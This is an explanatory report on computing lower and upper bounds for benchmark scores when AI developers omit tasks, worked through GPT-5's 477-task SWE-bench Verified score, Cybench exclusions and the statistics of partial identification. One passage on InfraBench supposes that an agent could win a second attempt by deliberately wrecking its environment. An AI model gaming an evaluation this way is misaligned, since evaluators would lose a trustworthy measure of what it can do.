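# Bounds on full-benchmark scores when AI developers report results on only some of the tasks

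## Why a published benchmark score may not cover the whole benchmark

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems, called tasks, that developers and outside testers give a model to measure how well it does some kind of work. On many coding benchmarks, the model either passes or fails each task. Results are usually summarized as a pass rate, which is the number of tasks passed divided by the number counted. Headlines seldom give the denominator. A reader who sees "74.9%" will normally assume that every task in the benchmark was counted, and often that is true. But a developer may find that some tasks will not run properly on its machines, leave them out, and divide by the number that remain. The resulting percentage is correct for the tasks it covers but does not show how the model would have done on the others.

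Reporting results on only some of the tasks does little harm when a developer compares its own models on the same reduced set. It becomes a problem when a rival reports results on the whole benchmark and the two percentages are close. The results on the excluded tasks are then missing data that could change which model ranks higher.

The example used throughout this report comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, such as bug reports, from twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must edit the code to resolve the issue. It passes if its edit satisfies the tests that came with the original human fix and breaks none of the tests that passed before. The model can't see either group of tests while it works.

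OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified with the researchers behind SWE-bench, an older and larger benchmark. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the older tasks for unclear issue texts and unfair tests. It also reports that testers sometimes could not reliably set up the separate software environment each task needs, so the tests failed whatever the model had written. OpenAI and its partners tried to fix this by packaging the environments in containers, which are self-contained bundles of software that should behave the same on any machine. Some tasks still did not run properly, and such tasks led to most of the omissions described below.

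### The case of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified. In a caption in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, OpenAI explained that the score omitted 23 of the benchmark's 500 problems, "whose solutions could not run on our infrastructure". It added that counting those 23 as failures would lower the score to 52.1%, which is a conservative figure for comparing GPT-4.1 with models tested on all 500. A footnote listed the 23 omitted tasks by their identifiers.

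Anthropic, a rival developer, released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and reported a score of 74.5%. In the methodology notes to *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), Anthropic stated that it scores all its Claude 4 models on the full 500 problems, while the scores of OpenAI's models are based on a subset of 477, and it linked to the GPT-4.1 announcement. This difference was therefore public before OpenAI released its next model.

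That model, GPT-5, followed two days later with a score of 74.9%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) again disclosed that OpenAI had omitted 23 of the 500 problems, and named each one. The list is identical to April's, so OpenAI cannot have based it on GPT-5's launch results. This time OpenAI did not report a second score. Its general announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5*, described the remaining 477 tasks as a fixed subset that the company had validated on its internal infrastructure and used for all its SWE-bench runs.

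The developer post gives two slightly different reasons for leaving out the 23 problems. Solutions to them "did not reliably pass" on OpenAI's infrastructure, according to the caption, while the footnote states that the problems "could not run" there. A solution that passes on some attempts has evidently run, so the difference affects what readers can assume about the missing results.

OpenAI's disclosure was good by the usual standards of launch posts. A careful reader could learn how many tasks were missing, which ones they were, and roughly why. The problem was that OpenAI used the headline score to call GPT-5 state of the art, when its lead over Claude Opus 4.1 was only 0.4 percentage points. On a 500-task benchmark, that lead is two tasks, far fewer than the 23 OpenAI had left out.

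Press coverage compared the two percentages anyway. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the score of Opus 4.1 as "slightly below GPT-5". Commentators who examined the scores more closely disagreed about how to treat the missing tasks. Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, called the result a "virtual tie" and recommended some caution until third parties had checked it. He also discussed a critic, named only as Graham, who had counted all 23 missing tasks as failures, which put GPT-5 below Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Mowshowitz thought this "maximally uncharitable" and therefore invalid.

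Graham's calculation counts the 23 omitted tasks as failures. OpenAI had used the same arithmetic for its own GPT-4.1 four months earlier and described the zeroes as conservative. The result is a poor estimate of GPT-5's true score, since GPT-5 may be able to solve tasks that will not run on OpenAI's machines. But it is a sound lower bound, because no model can do worse on 23 tasks than fail all of them. The objection that the calculation is uncharitable therefore applies only to its use as an estimate. The exchange did not include the matching upper bound, which counts all 23 tasks as passes. GPT-5's score on the full benchmark could be anything from about 71.5% to about 76.1%. Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% lies inside that range, so the published scores alone do not establish which model was ahead.

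Independent tests did not resolve the matter either. Mowshowitz cited results from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, in which Claude Opus 4.1 scored 63% and GPT-5 scored 59%. But Epoch ran GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, a setting that limits how long the model works through a problem before it answers, whereas OpenAI's 74.9% came from the high setting. (Mowshowitz guessed that the high setting would have raised Epoch's result to around 61%.) All these figures are far below the developers' own, which illustrates that a score also depends on the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control program through which a model attempts a task. OpenAI and Anthropic used different scaffolds, and no adjustment for the 23 tasks can correct for that difference. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed thorough checking of solutions, while Anthropic gave its model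 just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

The August 2025 comparison has no bearing on which developer leads today. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting the benchmark because many of its tests reject correct solutions and models had seen some of the problems in training. By 1 September 2026, the top score in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an independent ranking, was 97%, by Claude Opus 5, and Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores had saturated. The comparison is still useful as an example because both companies put their denominators in writing and one of them named every missing task.

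In its February post, OpenAI said the best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The 74.9% is GPT-5's score, but OpenAI did not mention there that it excludes 23 problems. Footnotes tend to get left out when a figure is repeated, even by the company that wrote them.

### How common the practice is

In its notes to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI describes exclusions like OpenAI's as fairly common in developers' evaluations. Epoch AI itself drops 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its infrastructure, typically because a test needs internet access or because the version of a project is incompatible with the other software the task specifies. It also reports that Anthropic used 489 tasks for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before Anthropic fixed the problems and moved to all 500.

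| Scores | Tasks counted | Tasks excluded | Excluded share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 4.6% |
| Epoch AI, its own runs | 484 | 16 | 3.2% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 | 2.2% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 models | 500 | 0 | 0% |

The scores in the first three rows differ in which tasks they cover, as well as how many, because each organisation removed the tasks that failed to run on its own machines. A score on 477 tasks and a score on 484 could have as few as 461 tasks in common. Anthropic later got all 500 tasks to run, so the obstacle lay at least partly in the testing equipment, and an excluded task is not necessarily defective.

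Evaluators may also leave tasks out to reduce costs. In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) reported tests of several newer models by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which ran only a subset of the tasks in most benchmarks to save money. Kan, Nanos and Kruse conceded that some of these subsets were not representative. On MCP Atlas, a benchmark in which models work through external software services, the tests covered 21 of 36 servers and skipped tasks that depended on services such as the database MongoDB. This omits a much larger share of the benchmark than leaving out 23 of 500 tasks. The selection also depended on the tasks' content, so there is less reason to expect the remaining tasks to resemble the omitted ones.

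### The full-benchmark score

The same notation covers all these cases. Let *N* be the number of tasks in the full benchmark, *n* the number in the reported subset (the tasks the published score is based on), and *m* = *N* − *n* the number of excluded tasks. Let *s* be the reported score and *q* the excluded-task pass rate, which is the rate at which the model would pass the excluded tasks if they ran properly under the same scaffold and settings. The developer publishes *N*, *n* and *s*, but outsiders don't know *q*, and the developer may not know it either.

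The model passes *ns* tasks in the reported subset and would pass *mq* of the excluded ones. Adding these and dividing by *N* gives

full-benchmark score = (*n*/*N*)*s* + (*m*/*N*)*q*

The full-benchmark score is the average of the pass rates on the reported tasks and the excluded tasks, weighted by each group's share of the benchmark.

We can check the formula against the two scores OpenAI published for GPT-4.1. Here *n*/*N* is 477/500, or 0.954, and *s* is 54.6%. If *q* is zero, the second term is zero and the formula gives 0.954 × 54.6%, or 52.1%, which matches OpenAI's second score. For GPT-5, the first term is 0.954 × 74.9%, or about 71.5%, and the second is 4.6 percentage points times *q*. Each excluded task that the model would pass adds 0.2 points. For Claude Opus 4.1, *m* is zero, so the reported score is the full-benchmark score.

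The press comparison treats 74.9% as GPT-5's score on the whole benchmark. This assumes that *q* equals *s* in the formula, meaning that the model would do exactly as well on the 23 missing tasks as on the 477 others. That may be close to the truth, but OpenAI did not publish results for the 23 tasks.

Since *q* must be between 0 and 1, the full-benchmark score must fall within a limited range, however little is known about the excluded tasks. Statisticians and economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions limit a quantity to a range but don't determine its exact value. The range is called the identification interval. Further assumptions about *q* can narrow it, but the narrower range is only as reliable as those assumptions.

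An identification interval looks like the margin of error in an opinion poll but measures a different kind of uncertainty. A margin of error measures sampling error, which comes from having a finite number of tasks or runs. Suppose a benchmark had 50,000 tasks and a developer left out 2,300 of them, the same 4.6% that OpenAI left out. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so it would be about a tenth of what it is with 500 tasks. The identification interval would still be 4.6 points wide, and only results on the excluded tasks, or a defensible assumption about them, could narrow it.

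A score based on all *N* tasks has an identification interval of zero width but still has sampling error. The size of that error depends on the claim. If the claim is about programming ability in general, the 500 tasks are a sample of the work that programmers do, and another 500 would have given a somewhat different score. If the claim is only that one model beats another on these 500 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no error, but chance still does, because the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

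The published score of 74.9% cannot come from a single run on 477 tasks, because 357 passes make 74.8% and 358 make 75.1%. The published 74.5% cannot come from a single run on 500 tasks either, because 372 passes make 74.4% and 373 make 74.6%. Presumably both companies averaged over several runs, though neither gave a number of runs in its launch post. The formula also holds for averages if *q* is the average pass rate on the excluded tasks.

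## Establishing which tasks were excluded, and why

The formula for the full-benchmark score needs three published numbers, *N*, *n* and *s*, and any of them can be misleading. Two scores reported under the same benchmark name may cover different tasks. A percentage may be an average over several runs or the best of several attempts. Tasks may be missing because the testing equipment failed, because the model failed, or because somebody removed them after seeing the results. Before calculating anything, it helps to write down exactly what each developer measured.

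### What to record

Establishing which tasks were excluded begins with identifying the version of the benchmark, because different versions can have the same number of tasks. For example, Terminal-Bench tests how well models carry out jobs at a computer's command line. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited the 89 tasks of version 2.0, repaired 28 of them and released version 2.1, also with 89 tasks. It then ran 19 agents (an agent is a model together with its scaffold) on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, and some agents' rankings changed by as many as three places. The developer Z.ai had earlier released its own corrected version, so "all 89 tasks" can now refer to three different tests.

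The next step is to find *n* and the names of the excluded tasks. These are seldom near the headline figure and usually appear in chart captions, footnotes to results tables, methodology notes, appendices or system cards, the technical reports that developers publish alongside their models. The names are worth copying in full, since two scores on 477 tasks are directly comparable only if they omit the same 23. The names also show how the exclusions are distributed. The 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's score come from eight of the benchmark's twelve projects, and seven of those tasks come from the plotting library Matplotlib.

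The metric matters as much as the denominator. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang et al., 2026) gave each agent three attempts at each of 12 repair jobs on computing infrastructure. The leading model, Fable 5, averaged 89.2% with partial credit, made a perfect repair in 77.8% of its attempts, and had at least one perfect attempt on 83.3% of the tasks. All three figures come from the same 36 attempts, and a developer could present any of them as the model's score in a launch post.

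The record should also include the number of runs and the date. The date matters because tasks can stop working without anyone editing them. Of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, 12 had broken at least partly because software packages, online services or web pages they relied on had changed since the benchmark's release. Two developers who test a few months apart may therefore find that different tasks fail to run.

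For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the published documents supply everything on this list except the number of runs.

### Checking the denominator

Arithmetic can sometimes show whether a reported percentage is possible for the stated number of tasks. Psychologists call the method GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means). It uses the fact that an average of whole numbers can take only certain values for a given sample size. *The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) applied it to 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals. Of the 71 articles that could be tested, 36 appeared to contain at least one average that was impossible for the stated sample size. *GRIM*, a guide to the software package scrutiny, which automates the check, notes that it also works for percentages. That includes pass rates, because a pass rate is an average of ones and zeros.

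You can check whether a single run on *n* tasks could produce a reported score by multiplying the score by *n* and converting the whole numbers on either side back into percentages. For GPT-5, 0.749 × 477 is 357.3, and neither 357 passes (74.8%) nor 358 (75.1%) gives the published 74.9%. Either the figure is an average over runs or it has a different denominator. Two runs on 477 tasks with 715 passes between them would give 74.9%, and so would one run on 478 tasks with 358 passes.

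Other scores in the same document can help decide between the two explanations. OpenAI listed seven SWE-bench Verified scores in its GPT-5 post, and five of them (74.9%, 71.0%, 69.1%, 54.6% and 23.6%) cannot come from one run on 477 tasks. A denominator of 478 would explain 74.9% but not 71.0%. Averaging two runs on 477 tasks would explain all seven scores, as would averaging any larger number of runs. Averaging is therefore the more likely explanation, and these scores give no reason to doubt the 477.

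For a single run on 477 tasks, this check would miss a wrong denominator about half the time, because the run has 478 possible scores and there are 1,001 percentages with one decimal place. With *k* runs on *n* tasks, the possible scores lie 100/(*nk*) percentage points apart. Once *nk* reaches 1,000, which takes three runs on a 477-task subset, every percentage with one decimal place is possible and the check cannot detect a wrong denominator. The check works best on small benchmarks, and it is useless when a developer rounds to whole percentages and the benchmark has 100 tasks or more.

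Sometimes a developer does not disclose *n*. The developer's earlier announcements may help, because exclusion lists can persist from one model to the next, as OpenAI's did. If the developer published the score both with and without the missing tasks counted as failures, dividing the first score by the second gives *n*/*N*. For GPT-4.1, 52.1 divided by 54.6 is 0.954, so, allowing for rounding, *n* was 477 or 478 out of 500. Published results for individual tasks are better still, because readers can count the tasks themselves.

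If none of this works, the remaining option is to ask the developer. Until the developer answers, *n* should be recorded as unknown, even if the developer mentions no exclusions, because that silence is weak evidence that there were none. Scores can still be compared under a stated assumption, for example that the developer left out the same tasks as last time.

### Reasons for leaving tasks out

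Whether an exclusion is likely to favour the model depends on why the task was excluded. If the reason depends on the model, and not only on the task and the machines used to run it, the excluded tasks may well be ones the model would have failed.

| Reason for exclusion | What it depends on | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution fails on the developer's machines | The task and the machines | Whether the list existed before the model's results |
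| The model's run crashed | Often the model | Whether the agent caused the crash |
| The task needs images | The model | Whether the model would simply have failed |
| The task needs internet access | The task and the test set-up | Whether rivals had access |
| Reviewers judged the task broken | The task, though model failures often guide the search | Whether reviewers examined passes too |
| The developer drew a random subset to save money | Neither | Whether the draw was really random |

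Of the non-random reasons for excluding a task, a failing reference solution is the least worrying. The reference solution is the human fix known to be correct, so if it fails, something is wrong with the task or the test setup, regardless of which model is being tested. In its GPT-5 post, OpenAI did not specify whether the solutions that failed to pass reliably were reference solutions or its models' attempts. Reference solutions seem the more natural reading, since OpenAI used the same list for two quite different models.

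Crashes are harder to classify. A run may stop because a cloud service went down, or because the agent used up the machine's memory. Even failures that the agent did not cause may affect some models more than others. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents gather enough evidence before taking steps such as issuing a refund. In one experiment, infrastructure failures left 194 of 1,980 planned runs without a score. The two set-ups that used the Qwen3.8 model lost 184 runs, nearly half of those planned for them, while six of the ten set-ups lost none. The researchers reached every model through an online interface, so trouble with one provider could produce this pattern. They sensibly published no accuracy figures for Qwen3.8 from that experiment.

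A lack of internet access and a lack of image support affect the score differently. If the testing environment blocks the internet, a task may fail for every model tested there, and its result is missing. A task that requires images still runs when the model cannot process them, but the model fails it, so leaving the task out hides a real weakness. Such a model can still complete some tasks that include images, though. Z.ai added a note to five Terminal-Bench tasks telling the agent that it could not view images and should find another way to process the content. The fair approach is to run tasks that include images and count the results, pass or fail.

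A random draw is the safest way to shorten a benchmark, because neither the model nor the content of the tasks influences which ones are left out. A subset chosen to save money may not be random. The SemiAnalysis tests described earlier skipped tasks that depended on particular outside services.

Exclusions are most dangerous when a developer makes them after seeing the results. Suppose a model passes 375 of 500 tasks, or 75.0%. The developer investigates the 125 failures and removes 23 that were affected by faulty equipment, which raises the score to 375 out of 477, or 78.6%. Because nobody investigated the passes, a task that works only some of the time stays in the score if it happened to work and is removed only if it happened to fail. The removals can therefore only raise the score, even though each is defensible by itself and no dishonesty is involved.

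Faults can also produce undeserved passes. In one Terminal-Bench task, a broken environment left the grading program without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted outputs it should have rejected. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired the task, the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. A developer who looks only at failures would miss such a task.

The remedy is to fix the list of excluded tasks before the run and use it for every model. OpenAI did this for GPT-5, at least in effect, by reusing its April list. Whether it did so for GPT-4.1 is less clear, because it published the list and the score together.

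### Whether flawed tasks should count

So far the target has been the score on the full benchmark, which assumes that every task in it should count. OpenAI's own audits cast doubt on that. In the first audit, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of those 82, the tests required details that the issue text did not. For example, one task from the code-checking tool Pylint can be passed only by a solution that contains a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the issue did not describe. One task from the mathematics library SymPy, for instance, describes one bug but has tests for three.

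The 59.4% rate applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, not to the whole benchmark. The audit did not cover 362 of the 500 tasks, so the 82 flawed tasks it found, 16.4% of the total, are a minimum. The audit also does not explain why OpenAI left 23 tasks out of GPT-5's score. The Pylint and SymPy tasks are not among those 23, so the score includes both.

A second audit covered SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review backed by a human researcher identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken (27.4%), while a separate group of engineers identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

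Developers have good reason to leave such tasks out. A test that rejects correct solutions measures something other than programming skill, and a model that passes it may have done so from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

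Broken tasks can also decide the order at the top of a ranking. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3% by the time of the second audit. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks can account for at most 70 percentage points of that score, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes were probably easy, since one flaw OpenAI looked for was tests lax enough to accept incomplete solutions.

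One argument for counting flawed tasks is that the claim being examined covers them. When a developer claims a higher score than a rival on SWE-bench Verified, the claim refers to a published set of 500 tasks, and the rival's score includes the flawed ones. Removing them from only one side would leave the two scores covering different tasks. It is also unclear which tasks to remove, since one review of SWE-Bench Pro would leave 531 tasks and the other 482.

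OpenAI chose tasks for its first audit because its own model had trouble with them. A search that starts from a model's failures will mostly find flaws that cause failures, so excluding the flawed tasks will tend to raise scores, especially for that model. Flaws that help models, such as lax tests, are easier to miss. In the second audit, the engineers named lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the automated review did so in only 4.1%.

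Repairing the tasks avoids much of this difficulty, because the benchmark stays the same size and nobody has to choose which tasks to discard. It also shows how much the flaws mattered. After the Terminal-Bench repairs, the average pass rate on one task rose from 5% to 80%, mostly because the grader had been rejecting valid solutions, while the rates on several others fell. But a repaired benchmark requires rerunning every model, which someone working from published documents cannot do.

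The target for checking a published ranking should therefore be the whole published benchmark, flaws included, in the version both developers used. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, this means all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For a claim about programming ability, a repaired set would be the better target, provided both models are run on it. In either case, one should choose the target before doing the calculation, since otherwise it is easy to pick the one that favours a preferred model.

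Under this target, a task with unfair tests still has a result. If the model failed it, the failure counts, even if it was undeserved. Only tasks without a usable result count as excluded.

### Missing results and observed failures

A run can end without an answer for many reasons, and evaluators disagree about which of them should count as failures, so it is not always clear whether a task has a usable result. Several benchmarks published in 2026 have explicit rules for this, and the rules differ enough to change a score.

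The simplest rule is to repeat a run when the equipment caused it to fail. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, had agents speed up 32 scientific programs and scored the agents by the share of running time saved. If the infrastructure or the model's online interface failed and stopped a run, they replaced it with another run chosen in advance, so that they could not pick a favourable one. If the agent ran out of time or memory, or produced incorrect output, they kept the result.

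Gao and colleagues repeated an attempt without penalty if the environment failed to start. Once the agent began work, they counted everything that happened, including damage the agent did to its own environment. Sometimes this damage kept the grading program from running, and those attempts received zero. This makes sense for a benchmark about repairing infrastructure, because an agent could otherwise get a second chance by wrecking the system.

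*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), which tests how agents deal with results that arrive from helper agents while they work, uses the opposite rule for missing scores. It reran attempts spoiled by infrastructure faults and did not replace the missing scores with zero. Any average with gaps had to be reported with the number of tasks and runs it included. But the benchmark did give zero when the agent's own decision caused the gap, by ending its run before the result it was supposed to handle had arrived.

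Both rules excuse faults in the equipment and penalize faults caused by the agent. They differ mainly in how they treat attempts that remain without a score. The same distinction between equipment and agent faults is useful for comparing published scores. A task that the agent had a fair chance at but failed is an observed failure and belongs in the reported subset. If something outside the agent's control prevented a result, the task is missing, and scoring it as zero is an assumption. The 52.1% that OpenAI gave for GPT-4.1 includes 23 such zeroes.

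Some cases are hard to classify this way. During the Accelerate Bench tests, the provider's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's runs because it had detected cybersecurity or biology content. Liu and colleagues counted these as failures, which gave the model 59.4%. It scored 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. Zero is the right score for customers who want to know what the product will do, since they will encounter the same safety system. But the three results are missing if the claim is about what the underlying model can do. Liu and colleagues published both figures and named the three tasks, so readers can use whichever figure suits their question.

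Lin and colleagues made this kind of double reporting part of their method. In some analyses they used only scored runs, and in a comparison of scaffolds they counted every planned run and treated unscored ones as failures. They also reported coverage, the share of planned runs that received a score. Coverage was 100% in their main evaluation, so the two methods gave identical results there.

Coverage can be much lower. In an analysis of why agents fail at Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues kept only trials that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout. They excluded the rest, roughly 27% of trials, as infrastructure failures. The filter is reasonable for studying how agents fail, but a developer who reported a score after discarding that share of its trials would have to show that discarding them did not favour its model.

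Keeping the timeouts mattered because treating them as missing would have helped some agents far more than others. Timeouts made up more than half of all failed trials, but the share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold.

OpenAI did not say in its GPT-5 post how it handled any crashed runs on the 477 tasks it counted. It could have repeated them, scored them as failures or left them out of the average. Any calculation from the published score has to assume that all 477 tasks have genuine results.

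## Computing the lowest and highest possible full-benchmark score

Computing the range of possible full-benchmark scores takes one multiplication and one addition, and requires no assumption about how the model would have done on the excluded tasks.

### Deriving the bounds

In the formula for the full-benchmark score, (*n*/*N*)*s* + (*m*/*N*)*q*, the only unknown is *q*. The score rises with *q*, so it is lowest when *q* is 0 and highest when *q* is 1:

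lowest score = (*n*/*N*)*s*

highest score = (*n*/*N*)*s* + *m*/*N*

These are the worst-case bounds. For GPT-5 they are the 71.5% and 76.1% given earlier.

With a single run, counting passes is often easier. If the model passed *P* tasks, the lower bound is *P*/*N* and the upper bound is (*P* + *m*)/*N*. *N* includes the *m* missing tasks, which count as passes only in the upper bound.

Published scores are rounded, so the bounds are slightly imprecise. A score given as 74.9% could be anywhere from 74.85% to 74.95%, which puts GPT-5's lower bound somewhere between 71.41% and 71.50%. This matters only when a rival's score almost equals a bound.

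The reported score always lies within the interval but is rarely in the middle. GPT-5's full-benchmark score could be up to 3.4 points lower than its reported score but only 1.2 points higher. In general, the full-benchmark score can be at most *s* × *m*/*N* below the reported score and at most (1 − *s*) × *m*/*N* above it, so the missing tasks can lower a high score more than they can raise it. The reverse is true for low scores. In the results table of its GPT-4.1 announcement, OpenAI reported 8.7% for GPT-4o mini with the same 23 tasks left out, so that model's full-benchmark score could be up to 0.4 points lower or 4.2 points higher.

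### Sharpness and width

A bound can be correct but needlessly loose. For example, GPT-5 would score at least 50% on the full benchmark, but the published numbers support a higher minimum. Statisticians call a bound sharp if it can't be tightened without more information.

Both worst-case bounds are sharp. Suppose GPT-5 would fail all 23 excluded tasks. Its full-benchmark score would then equal the lower bound. OpenAI would still have published the same *N*, *n* and *s*, because its calculation did not use those tasks, so no higher minimum can be guaranteed from these numbers. The same argument with 23 passes shows that the upper bound is sharp.

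In a single run, the model could pass any number of the excluded tasks from 0 to 23, which gives 24 possible full-benchmark scores, spaced 0.2 points apart from the lowest to the highest. A score averaged over several runs can also fall between these values.

The upper bound minus the lower bound is *m*/*N*, because the term that contains *s* cancels. The interval is therefore 4.6 points wide for any model tested on 477 of the 500 tasks, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini.

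The width also doesn't depend on how the developer chose the tasks, because the derivation assumes nothing about why tasks were left out. The bounds therefore hold even when reporting is selective. In the earlier example, a developer raised a score from 75.0% to 78.6% by removing 23 failures. The bounds are 75.0% and 79.6%, and the lower one is the true score.

The drawback is that the interval is no narrower when a developer has a good reason for leaving tasks out. A developer that picks 23 tasks at random gets an interval as wide as one that picks 23 tasks to make its model look better.

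### Origins in survey statistics

Statisticians have faced the same problem in surveys. In *Statistical Problems of the Kinsey Report* (1954), William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey reviewed Alfred Kinsey's 1948 study of the sexual behaviour of American men. The study included only people who agreed to be interviewed, and those who refused may have behaved differently. The three statisticians considered how much a percentage could change if everyone who refused shared the behaviour in question, or if none of them did. The bounds above use the same calculation, with excluded tasks in place of people who refused.

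For decades, few researchers developed the idea further. In his textbook *Sampling Techniques*, Cochran himself found such limits far too wide unless nearly everyone responded.

The economist Charles Manski revived this approach. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989) deals with outcomes that researchers can observe for only some people, such as wages, which are known only for those who have jobs. Manski showed that if the outcome has a known minimum and maximum, researchers can calculate limits on its average. They don't need to assume a model of how the people they observed differ from the rest, as economists usually had. In *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990), he extended the approach to comparisons of treatments, where half of the information is always missing because nobody can observe how a patient would have done on the treatment they didn't get. Joel Horowitz and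 Manski later applied it to randomized trials with missing data in *Nonparametric Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Missing Covariate and Outcome Data* (2000).

Two surveys cover the literature that followed. An example in Elie Tamer's *Partial Identification in Econometrics* (2010) is almost identical to the benchmark problem. A yes-or-no outcome is visible for only part of a population, so the overall rate is a weighted average of a known rate and an unknown one that could be anything from 0 to 1. Francesca Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) is longer and gives detailed attention to proving that bounds are sharp.

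Benchmarks suit the method better than most surveys do. Survey researchers usually estimate the share of missing answers from a sample, whereas *N* and *n* are exact counts. The share of missing tasks is also often small, and Cochran's complaint matters little when only 4.6% of tasks are missing.

### Intervals for published scores

Larger gaps occur on smaller benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks, all capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden text string as the solution. Anthropic's system cards have left out more of these tasks over time. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 left out one because of "infrastructural and timing constraints". Anthropic also left out one for Claude Opus 4.5, three for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and five for Claude Mythos Preview.

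| Model and benchmark | Tasks counted | Reported score | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SWE-bench Verified | 477 of 500 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 477 of 500 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% | 4.6 |
| A perfect score in Epoch AI's set-up, SWE-bench Verified | 484 of 500 | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4, Cybench (30 attempts per task) | 39 of 40 | 56.4% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 2.5 |
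| Claude Opus 4.5, Cybench | 39 of 40 | 82% | 80.0% | 82.5% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Cybench | 37 of 40 | 90% | 83.3% | 90.8% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Cybench | 37 of 40 | 93% | 86.0% | 93.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Cybench | 35 of 40 | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 12.5 |

The Epoch AI row is hypothetical. Epoch AI calculated in a footnote to its method that its 16 exclusions could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, which would happen if a model passed every other task and failed all 16. The possible error is smaller at ordinary scores. A model that scores 80% in Epoch AI's set-up could score 2.6 points lower or 0.6 points higher on the full benchmark.

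Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges it attempted in each of ten trials, which guarantees a score of only 87.5% on the full set of 40 Cybench challenges. Anthropic accurately reported a 100% success rate "across all tested challenges", but it also concluded that the benchmark was saturated. That is probably right, though the model might be unable to solve the other five challenges, in which case Cybench would still be of some use. Anthropic doesn't name those five in its Cybench results, so an outsider can't look up how hard they are.

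Similar arithmetic can show when something besides the exclusions has changed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% on 39 challenges in its own system card and 79% on 37 in the Claude Opus 4.6 card. If the 37 were among the original 39 and Anthropic had kept the old results, removing two challenges could not have lowered the score below 80.5%, even if the model had solved both every time. The drop must have had another cause, such as new runs or different grading. In the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic disclosed that it had since found grading errors that marked some successful submissions as incorrect. Such errors make scores too low, along with any bounds calculated from them.

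### Partial credit, repeated attempts and category averages

The derivation also works for tasks that aren't pass or fail, as long as each has a lowest possible score, *a*, and a highest, *b*. The average on the excluded tasks then lies between *a* and *b*, and the interval is (*b* − *a*) × *m*/*N* wide. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to turn known crashes in the web browser Firefox into working exploits and score 0, 0.5 or 1. The lowest and highest scores are still 0 and 1, so the bounds are the same as for pass-or-fail tasks. If a benchmark deducted a point for each wrong answer, scores would run from −1 to 1 and the interval would be twice as wide.

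Some scores have no maximum, such as how many times faster an agent made each program. A single missing result could then be arbitrarily large, so the mean has no upper bound, but the median usually does. If ten of 498 results are missing, the median of the full set must lie between roughly the 49th and 51st percentiles of the 488 known results, however extreme the missing ones are.

Averaging over runs also leaves the bounds unchanged, as long as the same tasks are missing from every run. If crashes removed individual runs, *m*/*N* becomes the share of planned runs with no result. For the two Qwen3.8 set-ups tested by Lin and colleagues, which lost nearly half of their planned runs, the interval would have been nearly 50 points wide. This version of the formula works only if the evaluator pooled all the runs. If the evaluator first averaged each task's surviving runs, readers can't work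 out the number of passes from the overall score and need results for each task to calculate the bounds.

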